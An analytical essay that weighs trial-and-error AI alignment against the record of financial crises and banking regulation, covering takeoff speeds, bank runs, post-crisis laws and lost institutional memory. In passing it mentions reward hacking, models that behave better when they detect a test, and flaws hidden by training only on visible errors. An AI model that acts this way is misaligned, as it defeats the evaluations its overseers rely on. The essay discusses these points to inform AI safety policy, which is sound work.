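# Financial Crises and Trial-and-Error AI Safety: How Far the Comparison Holds

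## What is being compared: trial-and-error AI safety and financial crises

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of it proceeds by trial and error, an approach called iterative alignment. A company builds a system, watches where it goes wrong, fixes what it can, and does the same with the next one. Finance is an obvious place to look for how well this approach works. People have been learning about financial safety from failures for a very long time, yet they still have financial crises, which are sudden losses of confidence in banks or markets that cut off credit and harm the wider economy. This raises the question of what to expect of AI safety if it also relies on learning from failures.

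*The Puzzling Persistence of Financial Crises*, by the economists Calomiris and Jaremski (2024), examines ten crises over two thousand years, the earliest in Rome in AD 33. The emperor Tiberius gave moneylenders eighteen months to comply with old limits on interest and with a rule that they hold part of their wealth in Italian land, both of which much of the elite had been ignoring. Lenders called in their loans, and land prices collapsed. The Senate then tried to prop prices up by ordering creditors to put two-thirds of their wealth into Italian land, but lenders hoarded cash for the purchases and prices fell further. The crisis ended when Tiberius provided 100 million sesterces for three-year, interest-free loans.

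Financial crises also provide an incentive to learn. In the more than 100 banking crises since 1980 that Calomiris and Jaremski cite, the median cost to governments of dealing with distressed banks was about 16% of GDP.

### Why the length of takeoff matters

The case for iterating depends on AI improving in steps small enough that people can learn something about the next system from the current one. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arriving in a single jump. On that view, the only way to practise for AGI was to treat existing systems with more caution than they deserved, which is how OpenAI explains its initial decision not to release GPT-2, a weak model by later standards. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each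 offering lessons for the next.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one round of trial and error with a model that could work on open-ended problems for long stretches. During limited internal use, staff saw it fail in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, gave users more control over the model, and then restored limited access.

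Small steps can still come quickly, though. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) assumes that AI ability rises gradually as computing power and research effort rise, but explicitly does not assume that it rises gradually over time. If AI systems take over AI research, each step could stay small while the steps come faster and faster, leaving people very little time to notice a new problem and react. The paper suggests that AI may then have to do more of the safety work as well. That might speed up the rounds of trial and error, provided the AI doing the work is trustworthy.

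They also rule out learning from severe harms, since developers can't wait for one to happen before deciding how to prevent it. The failures they hope to learn from are therefore mostly small or found in tests, whereas bank regulators have often had to learn from actual crises.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra asks what happens once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On a classic fast view, AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. Even on the slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years, and it takes that long only because AI must also automate the physical industry that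 produces its hardware. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

The length of a takeoff limits how many rounds of trial and error fit into it. Suppose one full round of building, observing, diagnosing and fixing takes three months, an invented but not unreasonable figure. A ten-year takeoff then has room for forty rounds, a one-year takeoff for four, and a three-month takeoff for one. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress in 2025 was at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, they reckoned, the same stretch would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, enough time for about two more rounds.

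Each round of trial and error would probably also teach less in a fast takeoff. According to *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, a slow takeoff would reveal many alignment problems in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, whereas in a fast one the danger would never look much more obvious beforehand than it does now.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%. Others expect a longer wait, though the disagreement is smaller than it may seem. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20% to an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any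 human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Even at Erdil's 20%, a safety plan that needs dozens of rounds of trial and error risks running out of time.

### One small bank, and then 2008

An imaginary bank can illustrate most of the finance needed for the comparison. It has assets worth 100, mostly loans. Its owners put in 5, and the other 95 comes from depositors and other lenders who can ask for their money back at short notice. The 5 is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first. If the assets lose 6% of their value, the bank has 94 and owes 95, so it is insolvent. If the owners had put in 10 and the lenders 90, the same loss would have left the owners with 4 and the lenders would have lost nothing. This is the reasoning behind a capital requirement, which makes a bank fund a minimum share of its assets with its owners' money.

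The bank can also fail without making a single bad loan. Suppose it keeps 10 in cash and 90 in loans, and a false rumour leads depositors to withdraw 30. The bank pays out its 10 in cash and has to sell loans quickly to raise the other 20. If buyers will pay only 80% of what the loans are worth, it must sell 25 of loans to raise 20. It loses 5, which was all the capital it had. If everybody withdraws, the bank can raise only 82 against the 95 it owes, so the last depositors in the queue won't get all their money back. Even a depositor who knows the rumour is false therefore has a reason to withdraw if other people seem likely to believe it. This is called a run, in which many depositors or lenders withdraw at once because each fears that the others will.

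Losses like these spread to other banks. If the forced sale pushes the market price of similar loans down by 6%, a second bank with the same 90 in loans loses 5.4 on paper. That wipes out its capital of 5, even though all its borrowers are still paying.

Governments have two standard remedies. They can insure deposits, so that depositors needn't worry about their place in the queue. Or a central bank can act as lender of last resort, lending to solvent institutions in a panic when nobody else will. Here it would lend the bank the missing 20 so that the bank could avoid the sale. Both remedies create what economists call moral hazard, which is taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Calomiris and Jaremski read the research on deposit insurance as showing that generous coverage tends to make the financial system riskier overall.

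Banks fail from rumour alone less often than the fame of that story suggests. In *Financial Crises*, the economic historian Hilt (2026) cites work by Correia and colleagues finding that most US banks that failed since the 1870s were fundamentally insolvent. The 6% loss is the better model for those banks. Where there was a run, it may have affected when the bank failed more than whether it failed.

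The 2008 crisis involved both mechanisms. Interest rates were low, years of calm had made risk look small, and US house prices rose from the mid-1990s until 2006. Lenders relaxed their standards so far that they accepted mortgages without supporting documents. (Calomiris and Jaremski blame much of this on political pressure to widen home ownership, but that reading is contested.) Financial firms packaged the mortgages into securities, and many of the firms holding them were "shadow banks", which borrow short and lend long as the small bank does but without insured deposits. When house prices fell, the securities lost value, outsiders could not tell which firms held the worst of them, and short-term lenders pulled their money out. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, some credit markets froze, and governments and central banks carried out enormous rescues. Hilt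 attributes the damage partly to the panic and partly to the losses, which left many institutions with too little capital to keep lending.

### Five links between a failure and a lesson

A failure makes the next system safer only if several things happen in turn.

1. **Somebody notices the failure.** People with something to lose will often hide it. Bankers concealed losses or insider loans in the Florida land bust of the 1920s, and again in Mexico and Korea in the 1990s. With AI there is a further worry, that training a system on the errors people can see will leave it with the errors they can't.

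2. **Society survives it**, with enough left intact to respond. Modern economies have come through every financial crisis so far. Whether AI will be as forgiving is in dispute, and *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* imagines an inventor who must get the engine right first time or die.

3. **Investigators find the real cause.** The Roman Senate thought the trouble was too little demand for land and made things worse. Historians still disagree about whether the crash of 1929 reflected overpriced shares or the Federal Reserve's wish to bring them down.

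4. **Those in charge adopt a fix and keep it.** Knowing is not enough here. In later work, Calomiris and Jaremski, in *The Political Economy of Financial Crises*, argue that many crises are predictable and preventable, and recur because the arrangements that cause them suit politically influential groups.

5. **The next danger resembles the last one** closely enough for the fix to help. Deposit insurance generally ended major panics in the ordinary commercial banks of rich countries. Hilt notes that panics then came back among lenders whom the insurance did not cover.

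The chain can be weak even when each link looks fairly sound. If each link held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about one time in three. This figure is only an illustration, because the assumption of independence is unrealistic. For instance, a well-understood cause makes a good fix easier to defend. But the calculation explains how a field full of competent people can learn a great deal and still be caught unprepared.

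In the episode with the long-running model, OpenAI noticed the problem, survived it and fixed it quickly. Many alignment researchers worry that the fixes may not carry over to a much more capable model. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview with Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center. He expects better grading, and fixes for reward hacking (an AI system scoring well on its objective without doing what its developers intended), to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

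### Two arguments from the same record

People draw opposite lessons from all this. The pessimistic argument, written out, goes like this:

1. Finance is rich and heavily regulated, has centuries of failures to study, and gives governments and firms strong reasons to prevent the next one.
2. It keeps having serious crises anyway.
3. AI developers and their regulators are no better placed to learn from failures than their counterparts in finance.
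4. So AI safety by trial and error will keep having serious failures too.

And the optimistic one:

1. Societies went into most financial crises without knowing how to prevent them, and muddled through.
2. Afterwards they built safeguards, and some of the safeguards worked.
3. Failures of AI will leave people similarly able to recover and improve.
4. So AI safety can get by in the same way.

Writers usually make more modest versions of the comparison. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* cites bank regulators' slow response to mortgage-backed derivatives before the crisis and advises, without predicting failure, that AI governance has to adapt as fast as circumstances change. Mehta (2026) is more hopeful. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* argues that the post-2008 reforms addressed a problem much like the one AI governance now faces, and adapts six of their mechanisms to AI companies.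 The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* shares the underlying attitude without relying on banking. It recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence could backfire.

The pessimist is right that finance keeps failing, but Hilt finds essentially no financial crises between the 1940s and the 1970s, when regulation was rigid and governments had a strong role in deciding who got credit. Crises returned after many countries liberalised. The timing alone doesn't prove that the rules prevented crises, but it makes it hard to conclude that crises are inevitable.

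Calomiris and Jaremski would say that the calm meant giving up some of the benefits of risk-taking. In their account, crises persist partly because new markets carry risks that nobody can know in advance, and partly because risk-taking benefits political coalitions that receive subsidies, individuals who can keep the gains and leave others with the losses, and sometimes whole countries. England and France took up risky financial innovations around 1700 because they were behind in a contest between empires, and the losers of such contests tended to be taken over. On this view, a good part of what looks like failure to learn is unwillingness to give up these benefits. That changes what the pessimist's argument is about, but I doubt it weakens the argument.

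AI companies also face competitive pressure, and Shah and colleagues write that shared standards would have to prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

The optimist's argument depends almost entirely on its third premise, that people will be able to recover. Financial history can't establish that for AI, because societies recovered from every crisis in the sample. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long pessimistic about alignment, makes a similar point in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI objects that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence depends on unproven assumptions, and that OpenAI is responsible for proving them.

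The two conclusions are also compatible. AI could keep causing serious failures, and people could keep surviving them and fixing the problems, much as they have with banking since the nineteenth century. The important disagreement is over whether one of the failures will be too large to recover from.

### What an analogy can establish

Financial history can show that a mechanism of failure exists. For example, a sound bank can fail because of what people believe about it, and a safeguard can work as designed while the danger moves to institutions it doesn't cover. Both have happened, so anyone designing rules for AI has reason to check for equivalents.

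Using the frequency of banking crises to estimate the probability of AI failures would require some reason to think that the same kind of process produces both. Calomiris and Jaremski are wary of assuming this even within finance. The ten crises they examine have no single story in common, and they reject studying crises as data points separate from their history, a method they liken more to physics than to evolutionary biology.

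The two fields also differ in obvious ways. The small bank's assets of 100 always equal its capital of 5 plus its debts of 95, and an inspector can check the sum. Mehta concedes that AI capability has no such accounting identity, that no market continuously reprices the risk of an AI company, and that no central bank could step in after a misaligned system had spread. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) likewise contrasts the relatively well-defined parameters of financial markets with the opacity of AI systems. Most of these differences count against the optimist. But AI developers have at least one advantage over economists, who cannot rerun the 2008 crisis. Developers can often save a copy of the model that failed and put it back in the same situation a thousand times, changing one thing at a time.

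The comparison with finance is therefore useful for choosing what to measure in AI itself. Two such measurements are how long a flaw existed before anybody noticed it and how often a failure returns after developers have announced a fix. Perhaps the most telling measurement, which comes from the fifth link, is how many of a new model's serious failures would have shown up in tests built from the previous model's failures.

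## Counting what each crisis taught

A researcher can roughly count how often the rules written after one financial crisis covered the next. For each crisis, the researcher would record what failed, what people concluded, what rule they adopted and how long that took, then check whether the next crisis arose in a way the rule covered.

The United States suits this exercise because most of the rules it adopted after one crisis were still in force when the next one began. The legal scholar Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, takes three modern US banking crises from the economic literature: 1929–33, 1984–91 and 2007–10. The panic of 1907 also belongs on the list because it led to the creation of the country's central bank.

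### Four American crises and their rules

The panic of 1907 took hold among New York's trust companies, which did much of what banks did. They did not, as Moen and Tallman explain in *The Panic of 1907*, belong to the New York Clearing House, through which the city's bankers supported one another in a panic. Real GDP fell by more than 10% in the surrounding recession, about twice the fall in 2007–08, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog. In 1908 Congress passed a stopgap law, which the Boston Fed's *Financial Reform in the 20th Century* calls a "temporary palliative", and set up a commission to study the problem. President Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act in December 1913, giving the country a lender of last resort. The Minneapolis Fed's *Born of a Panic* counts 1907 as the worst of four national banking panics in 34 years, so reform came only after four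 panics and took another six years to become law.

The next crisis was far worse, although the Federal Reserve had the means to fight it. According to Calomiris and Jaremski, it kept money tight through falling prices and waves of bank failures, and most of its leaders thought they had already been too lenient with speculators. Laws against branch banking made matters worse because they had left the country with thousands of single-office banks that could not spread their risks, so a farming slump in one region could bring down the banks there. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933 but mostly kept the limits on branches. Canada, which had large branch banks and no deposit insurance, had no bank failures in those years, so Congress may have been able to remove the weakness by allowing more branches instead of insuring deposits against it.

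The savings and loan associations of the 1980s took insured deposits and made long mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, many were soon paying depositors more than their mortgages earned, and became insolvent. Deposit insurance had stopped the runs that used to force hopeless banks to close, and regulators let many of the insolvent associations stay open in the hope that they would recover. Some then gambled on risky property loans, a clear case of moral hazard. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 therefore requires regulators to impose tougher restrictions on a bank as its capital falls through set thresholds, and eventually to close it.

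That rule depended on measured capital, and before 2008 measured capital looked fine. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, studied 347 US banks and similar firms. Among those that reported the main regulatory capital ratio at the end of 2006, the average was above 10%, and even the lowest was above the legal minimum. Twenty-six of the 347 had failed by the end of 2009. Much of the danger also built up in shadow banks, which the 1991 law did not cover. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, and regulators from the main economies agreed on the higher capital requirements known as Basel III. The Federal Reserve also began regular stress tests, which estimate whether each large bank's capital would survive a hypothetical severe recession.

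No crisis on the scale of 2008 has yet tested these newer rules. The nearest thing to such a test came in March 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank after rising interest rates had cut the value of its government bonds. Most of those depositors held more than the insurance limit. Stress tests in the preceding years had mostly covered recessions with low interest rates.

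| Crisis | What failed | Lesson drawn | Main rule, and the wait for it | How the next trouble got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Trust companies outside the bankers' mutual-support association | The country needs a lender of last resort | Federal Reserve Act, 1913 (six years) | The Federal Reserve could lend but largely held back |
| 1930–33 | Thousands of banks, many small and tied to one region | Depositors need protection | Deposit insurance, 1933 (under three years from the first wave of failures) | Insured lenders became insolvent without a run and stayed open |
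| 1984–91 | Savings and loan associations and some banks | Regulators must act early | Early-intervention law, 1991 (seven years from 1984) | Capital looked adequate until late, and much of the risk was in shadow banks |
| 2007–10 | Mortgage securities and the firms that funded them with short-term debt | Large firms need more capital and closer checks | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010, then Basel III and stress tests (about two years from Lehman's collapse) | No full test yet; in 2023, interest-rate losses and uninsured deposits |

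None of the three rules that were in place for a later major crisis prevented it, but they fell short in different ways. In the early 1930s the Federal Reserve had the right tool but barely used it. Deposit insurance worked as intended but also let insolvent lenders keep operating. The 1991 law relied on a number that gave no warning. The common complaint that regulators prepare for the previous crisis fits 2008 fairly well but hardly fits the early 1930s.

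Each of these problems has a plausible equivalent in AI. A company might be reluctant to use its authority to withdraw a model. A filter that catches bad outputs might keep a badly flawed model in service longer. A safety score might stay high until something goes wrong.

### Fifty quiet years

Counting only the crises makes financial regulators look worse at learning than they are. If a rule permanently prevents one kind of crisis, the next has to be of a different kind, so we should expect new kinds of crisis whether regulators are learning well or badly. The time until the next crisis is better evidence of how well they are learning.

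By Romano's dates, the US went half a century without a banking crisis, from the end of the bank failures in 1933 until 1984. If crises arrive at random with an average gap of T years, the chance of none in 50 years is e^(−50/T). Before the Federal Reserve, there were four panics in 34 years, an average gap of 8.5 years. At that rate, the chance of 50 years without a crisis is about 0.3%, so something had almost certainly changed. In recent decades, though, the typical rich country has had a systemic crisis only once in 43 years, a figure that Danielsson takes from Laeven and Valencia in *Here's how to avoid systemic economic crises in future*. With that gap, the chance of 50 years without one is about 31%, so a regulator in such a country could do nothing useful for a whole career and still look successful.

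Deposit insurance partly explains the American calm, because depositors mostly stopped making runs on ordinary banks. But the panic of 1933 ended before the insurance started in January 1934. President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country on 6 March 1933, the government checked their condition, and nearly 75% had reopened by the end of the month, with deposits flowing back in. Countries without deposit insurance were also calm after the war, and Hilt notes that the calm ended after many countries liberalised.

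This suggests that regulation did much to prevent crises, mainly through blunt rules that limited what banks could do. Fast growth after the war probably helped too. The AI equivalent of those rules would be limits on what systems may do or how quickly developers may scale them up, which goes well beyond what iterative alignment usually involves.

The restrictions also had costs. Kaminsky and Schmukler (2008), in *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain*, cite research finding that lifting them added about one percentage point to annual growth. To test whether countries learn to cope with freer markets, they dated the liberalisation of banking, stock markets and international capital flows in 28 countries between 1973 and 2005, and identified 222 cycles of boom and crash in share prices. In the first four years after liberalisation, booms were about 25% larger than under the old controls and crashes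 about 13% larger. After that, both were about 20% smaller than under the controls.

Most of the early turbulence came from emerging economies, where booms and crashes both grew by about 35% at first. Their crashes later returned only to their old size. In rich countries, crashes did not grow even at first, and they eventually shrank to about 70% of their old size. Countries mostly adopted reforms such as better property rights and transparency after liberalisation, so they worked out many of the safeguards by trial and error once their markets were already open.

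This is probably the best evidence that a financial system can learn without going back to rigid controls, but it has limits. Share prices can swing without a banking crisis. The later, calmer years exclude countries that had reversed their liberalisation, including those that reimposed controls after a bad crash. The data also stop in 2005, when rich countries looked calm, about two years before the worst crisis since the 1930s.

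### Banks that did badly twice

A country can adopt good rules while its banks learn little. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested this by comparing how the same 347 firms fared in two crises. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, investors rushed to safe assets, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly went bankrupt. Robert Rubin, then US Treasury Secretary, called it the worst financial crisis in fifty years. Bank shares fell an average of 26% from the start of August to their lowest point that year.

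The banks that suffered most in the 1998 crisis should have done relatively well in the next one if they had learned from their losses, and badly again if those losses came from a way of doing business that they did not change.

Banks that did badly in 1998 did badly again in 2007–08. On average, for every 10 percentage points more that a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost a further 6.6 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. The worst-hit fifth of banks in 1998 did almost 23 points worse in the later crisis than the least-hit fifth, or 17 points worse after allowing for differences such as size and debt.

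Firms with lower returns in 1998 were also more likely to fail later. Across the sample, 7.5% of firms failed. A 1998 return one standard deviation lower (about 12.5 percentage points) was associated with a failure probability 5 percentage points higher.

The pattern was no different among the firms that had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006, about 43% of the total, so stubborn bosses don't seem to explain it. Firms that suffered in both crises relied more on short-term funding, had more debt and had grown faster in the three years before each crisis. In March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, its chief executive, who had also been in charge in 1998, told a reporter that "We learned a ton in '98".

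The study only compares banks with each other, so it cannot rule out that all of them became somewhat safer. It also leaves out banks that disappeared between the two crises. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that a risky business may have been a sensible choice for shareholders, if the profits in good years outweighed the greater chance of failure. In that case the banks already understood the danger and would have learned little from another crisis.

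*Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?* (Bouwman and Malmendier, 2015) provides evidence on the other side. In US bank data from 1984 to 2010, banks that had survived a period with too little capital tended to hold more of it and take less risk 10 to 25 years later. Seeing many other banks fail had the opposite effect. The 1998 crisis may have been too mild to make banks more cautious, which would reconcile the two studies. Share prices fell sharply, but within six months the typical bank's shares had risen 12% from their low, and few banks had come close to running out of capital.

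If AI companies behave like this, they may learn a lot from their own close calls and much less from other companies'. A company can also fix the fault that embarrassed it but keep the release schedule that let the fault through, much as banks kept their short-term funding. Researchers could usefully check how often a company's new model repeats a failure that a competitor has already published.

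### Why crises persist, and whether AI is any different

The ten crises that Calomiris and Jaremski compared follow no single pattern. Asset prices had boomed before six of them, including the two bubbles of 1720 and the US crisis of 2008, so a regulator who had learned to prevent every boom would still have faced the other four. Politically motivated subsidies for risk contributed to seven. The crises struck both new markets, such as Florida land in the 1920s, and old ones, such as US banking in the 1930s. Calomiris and Jaremski know of no evidence of fraud in four of the ten.

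Calomiris and Jaremski chose the ten to show how varied crises are, so these proportions are weak evidence about crises in general. A sample of crises also cannot show how many others good rules prevented. These limits matter because they end with the strong claim that lists of reforms have failed to prevent crises and will go on failing. They do expect to find a limited number of recurring types, and are working on a book covering about thirty crises.

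Of their four reasons why crises persist, the one that applies most directly to AI is that new products carry risks nobody can yet know. As they put it, nobody could learn the value of Florida land in 1924 by introspection. Nobody can predict just by thinking about it what a new model will do when millions of people use it, either. Developers can test a model before selling it, but they learn only how it behaves in the situations someone thought to try.

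People also hide the risks they take from those who might stop them. In Florida, fraud became a major problem only once losses loomed, because bankers then had the most to conceal. An AI company that got a bad test result shortly before a launch would also be tempted to hide it. A duty to report results is therefore most valuable when the company least wants to report them. A further complication is that an AI model, unlike a loan book, may behave better when it detects a test.

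People in power can also benefit from risk. In Spain before 2008, regional and municipal politicians controlled the lending of local savings banks, which fed a housing boom. Governments that want to lead in AI, and investors who have funded that effort, have similar reasons to tolerate danger. Cheap mortgages led millions of ordinary voters to support risky lending, and cheap AI could lead people who come to rely on it to support risky models.

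The remaining reason is that society may gain from the risk. A government in an AI race might feel that it has as little choice as England and France did around 1700. But Calomiris and Jaremski treat crises as a harm that societies accept in return for growth, national sovereignty and representative government. This assumes that society survives to enjoy the benefits, which is disputed for superintelligent AI.

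### Laws written in a hurry

Even when a crisis leads to a new law, the law may be based on the wrong lesson. Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* explains why this is likely. Politicians who want re-election have to be seen doing something when the causes are least clear, so they turn to proposals already drafted for another purpose. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals, imposed board and audit rules that had little research behind them. In Romano's view, these rules made no apparent difference to how well financial firms withstood the crisis five years later.

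The laws have also grown much longer. The Federal Reserve Act is 31 pages long, the Banking Act of 1933 is 37 and Dodd-Frank is 848. (The older laws have narrower margins, but this accounts for little of the difference.) Dodd-Frank told regulators to write 400 further rules and carry out 87 studies, and by its first anniversary they had missed 104 deadlines. Mistakes in these laws last because Congress rarely returns to a subject it regards as settled. For example, it took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one expensive audit requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley. Romano recommends sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators review and renew it, and waivers that let regulators try small experiments.

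Romano's later paper tests whether crises drive US banking law. Romano takes the deposit insurer's list of the most important statutes and removes those not specifically about banking, which leaves 25 between 1927 and 2010. Ten of them passed during a crisis or within two years of its end. Those periods cover 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed an important banking law about once every two years during them and about once every four years otherwise. The laws from those periods also contained more regulation than the others.

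Still, 15 of the 25 came at other times. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) argues that many kinds of event lead to financial laws, and this count gives it some support. It also suggests that safety laws can be passed without waiting for a disaster.

The four American crises give only mixed support to the complaint about haste. Congress took six years to create the Federal Reserve and had a commission study the question, but the new institution failed its first severe test. Congress created deposit insurance within months of the worst panic in the country's history, and depositor runs on ordinary banks then largely disappeared for decades. Four cases can't settle the matter, but they don't suggest that long study is enough to get a rule right.

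Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, thinks that the alternative to a hurried law is usually no law. Investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while the financial industry is compact and well funded, so the industry normally gets its way. A crisis briefly lets ambitious politicians win support by organising the public. Once public anger fades, regulators weaken the new law as they implement it, enforcement declines, and legislators eventually cut the law back. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Efforts to prevent system-wide risk suffer most, because even investors' usual representatives may side with the industry if they fear that stricter rules will reduce lending and jobs.

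Ohlrogge (2022) notes in *Financial Crises and Legislation* that scholars on both sides usually accept that crises produce the laws. The important point on which Romano and Coffee disagree is what happens afterwards. Romano thinks bad rules last too long, and Coffee thinks good ones don't last long enough. Both could be right about different rules. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, saying that heavy regulation acts as "a bit of a moat" around the firm's business. Large firms have little reason to fight rules that keep competitors out, but strong reason to fight those that reduce their own profits. Coffee noted that by 2012 regulators had already significantly relaxed Dodd-Frank's rules on executive pay.

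This makes sunset clauses risky. If Coffee is right, a safety law with an expiry date would come up for renewal just when the public had lost interest and the industry had regained its influence. An AI law might reasonably set an expiry date for its technical details, which will go out of date quickly, but not for the basic duty to test systems and report failures.

Danielsson worries instead that rules can make a crisis more likely even if every firm obeys them. He thinks a systemic crisis is now more likely than ever, because regulation pushes firms to respond to the same measurements in the same way. By contrast, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said in 2017 that reforms had fixed the faults that caused the global crisis.

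Suppose ten banks hold the same bonds, and a common rule makes each bank sell 10 when measured risk passes a threshold. One bank's sale might hardly move the price, but all ten together will push it down, which raises measured risk and forces more sales. Under different rules, some of the banks might have been buying. The measurements are also poor, because risk models are fitted almost entirely to data from ordinary days. They understate the danger in the calm before a crisis and overstate it afterwards. Danielsson concludes that regulation cannot deliver stability, efficiency and uniformity at once, and would give up some uniformity, partly by putting lighter rules on new kinds of firm.

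The mechanism is convincing, but the claim that a crisis is more likely than ever is very hard to check because crises come decades apart. The American banks that failed in 2023 were also medium-sized and under lighter rules than the largest banks, so they are not an obvious example of harm from uniformity. And lighter rules for unfamiliar firms could bring back the problem of 1907, when the panic started among trust companies outside the bankers' own safety arrangements.

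The warning about uniformity still applies to AI. If every company has to pass the same safety tests, they will all adjust their models until they pass and may all miss the same flaw. Several independent testers, each keeping some tests private, would provide much of the variety Danielsson wants without loosening the rules for anyone.

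## Estimating what is forgotten between crises

Coffee's sine curve describes how laws weaken once the public stops being angry. Lessons can also be lost when the bankers who learned them leave or retire, and when investors who never lived through a bad market replace those who did. Economists have studied all three kinds of loss.

### Loan officers, investors and politicians

Berger and Udell (2003), in *The institutional memory hypothesis and the procyclicality of bank lending behaviour*, propose that banks gradually lose skill at lending. Just after a wave of bad loans, a bank's loan officers know which borrowers failed and which contract terms limited the losses. Over time some of them leave or are promoted, newcomers arrive who have never seen such a wave, and the veterans get out of practice. The bank's internal reviewers also get worse at judging loan officers, because they rely largely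 on how many of each officer's loans go bad, and in good years hardly any do.

To test this, Berger and Udell used more than 200,000 observations of lending growth at US banks between 1980 and 2000. For each bank, they found the year in the past decade when its loans performed worst, then checked whether lending grew faster as that year receded. Each further year added about 0.53 percentage points to business loan growth, so five years added about 2.65 points, a large increase relative to average growth of 6.52%. The pattern held for small and large banks, and also after controlling for whatever affected all banks in the same year, so a general boom doesn't explain it.

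Faster lending doesn't prove forgetting. A bank that has repaired its finances may sensibly want to lend more. Berger and Udell adjust for each bank's financial health, but they cannot observe what its loan officers know. In a Federal Reserve survey, large banks reported tightening their credit standards in about 10% of cases between 1990 and 2000 and easing them in only about 5%. Managers may have been reluctant to tell their regulator that they had eased standards, or standards may have slipped without their noticing, which would fit the theory.

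Ordinary turnover can remove a lot of experience. If one in ten loan officers leaves each year (an invented figure), about 21% of those who saw a bust are still at the bank fifteen years later. If the bank has also increased its number of loan officers by 5% a year, they make up about 10% of the total. Fifteen years is roughly the time between the early-intervention law of 1991 and the start of the 2007–10 crisis.

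Investors' beliefs seem to fade more slowly. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2009) combined surveys of American households from 1964 to 2004 with the returns that shares and bonds had earned during each household's lifetime. Recent returns affected people's investments most, but returns from early in life still influenced them decades later. This can explain why relatively few young households owned shares in the early 1980s, after a bad decade for the stock market, and why relatively many did in the late 1990s, after a boom. Both groups could have looked up the same long history of share prices, so having access to that history evidently did not have the same effect as living through it.

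The effect may depend on upbringing. In *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, Cordes and Dierkes (2017) used economic growth instead of share returns and found a similar pattern among people raised in West Germany's market economy, but not among everyone they studied.

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018) compares the politics of ten famous booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to Spain's housing crash. In almost every case, governments loosened financial regulation before the crash, and everywhere except Spain the loosening intensified in the final five years before it. After the crash they tightened regulation again, usually once voters had replaced the ruling party. Britain's Bubble Act of 1720, which banned new joint-stock companies unless Parliament approved them, lasted about a century. Parliament repealed it in 1825, under intense lobbying, at the height of the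 next bubble.

Dagher also shows that staffing at US financial regulators jumped around 1990 and then fell almost continuously, returning to its mid-1980s level at the height of the housing boom. Much of the jump came from hiring people to deal with failed banks, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. More seriously, Dagher, like Calomiris and Jaremski, looked only at crises, so the comparison can't show how many episodes of deregulation ended harmlessly. Sweden fits the pattern least. It deregulated its banks in the 1980s without letting supervision weaken, but it still had a crisis.

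Politicians may loosen rules even if they remember the last crisis well. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which competent politicians take risks with regulation as a signal to voters, and electoral incentives make rules too loose in good times. Better records or longer memories would do little to change those incentives.

### What twenty quiet years are worth

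Forgetting can also look like sound reasoning. Suppose an official believes that the chance of a crisis is 1 in 20 each year, and holds this belief about as firmly as if it came from 20 years of experience with one crisis in them. The official can then update it by adding new crises and new years to the old ones:

estimated yearly chance = (1 + new crises) / (20 + new years)

If four crises occur in the next 100 years, the estimate becomes 5/120, or about 4.2%. If the last 20 of those years pass without a crisis, a younger official who starts with the same belief but remembers only those 20 years will estimate 1/40, or 2.5%.

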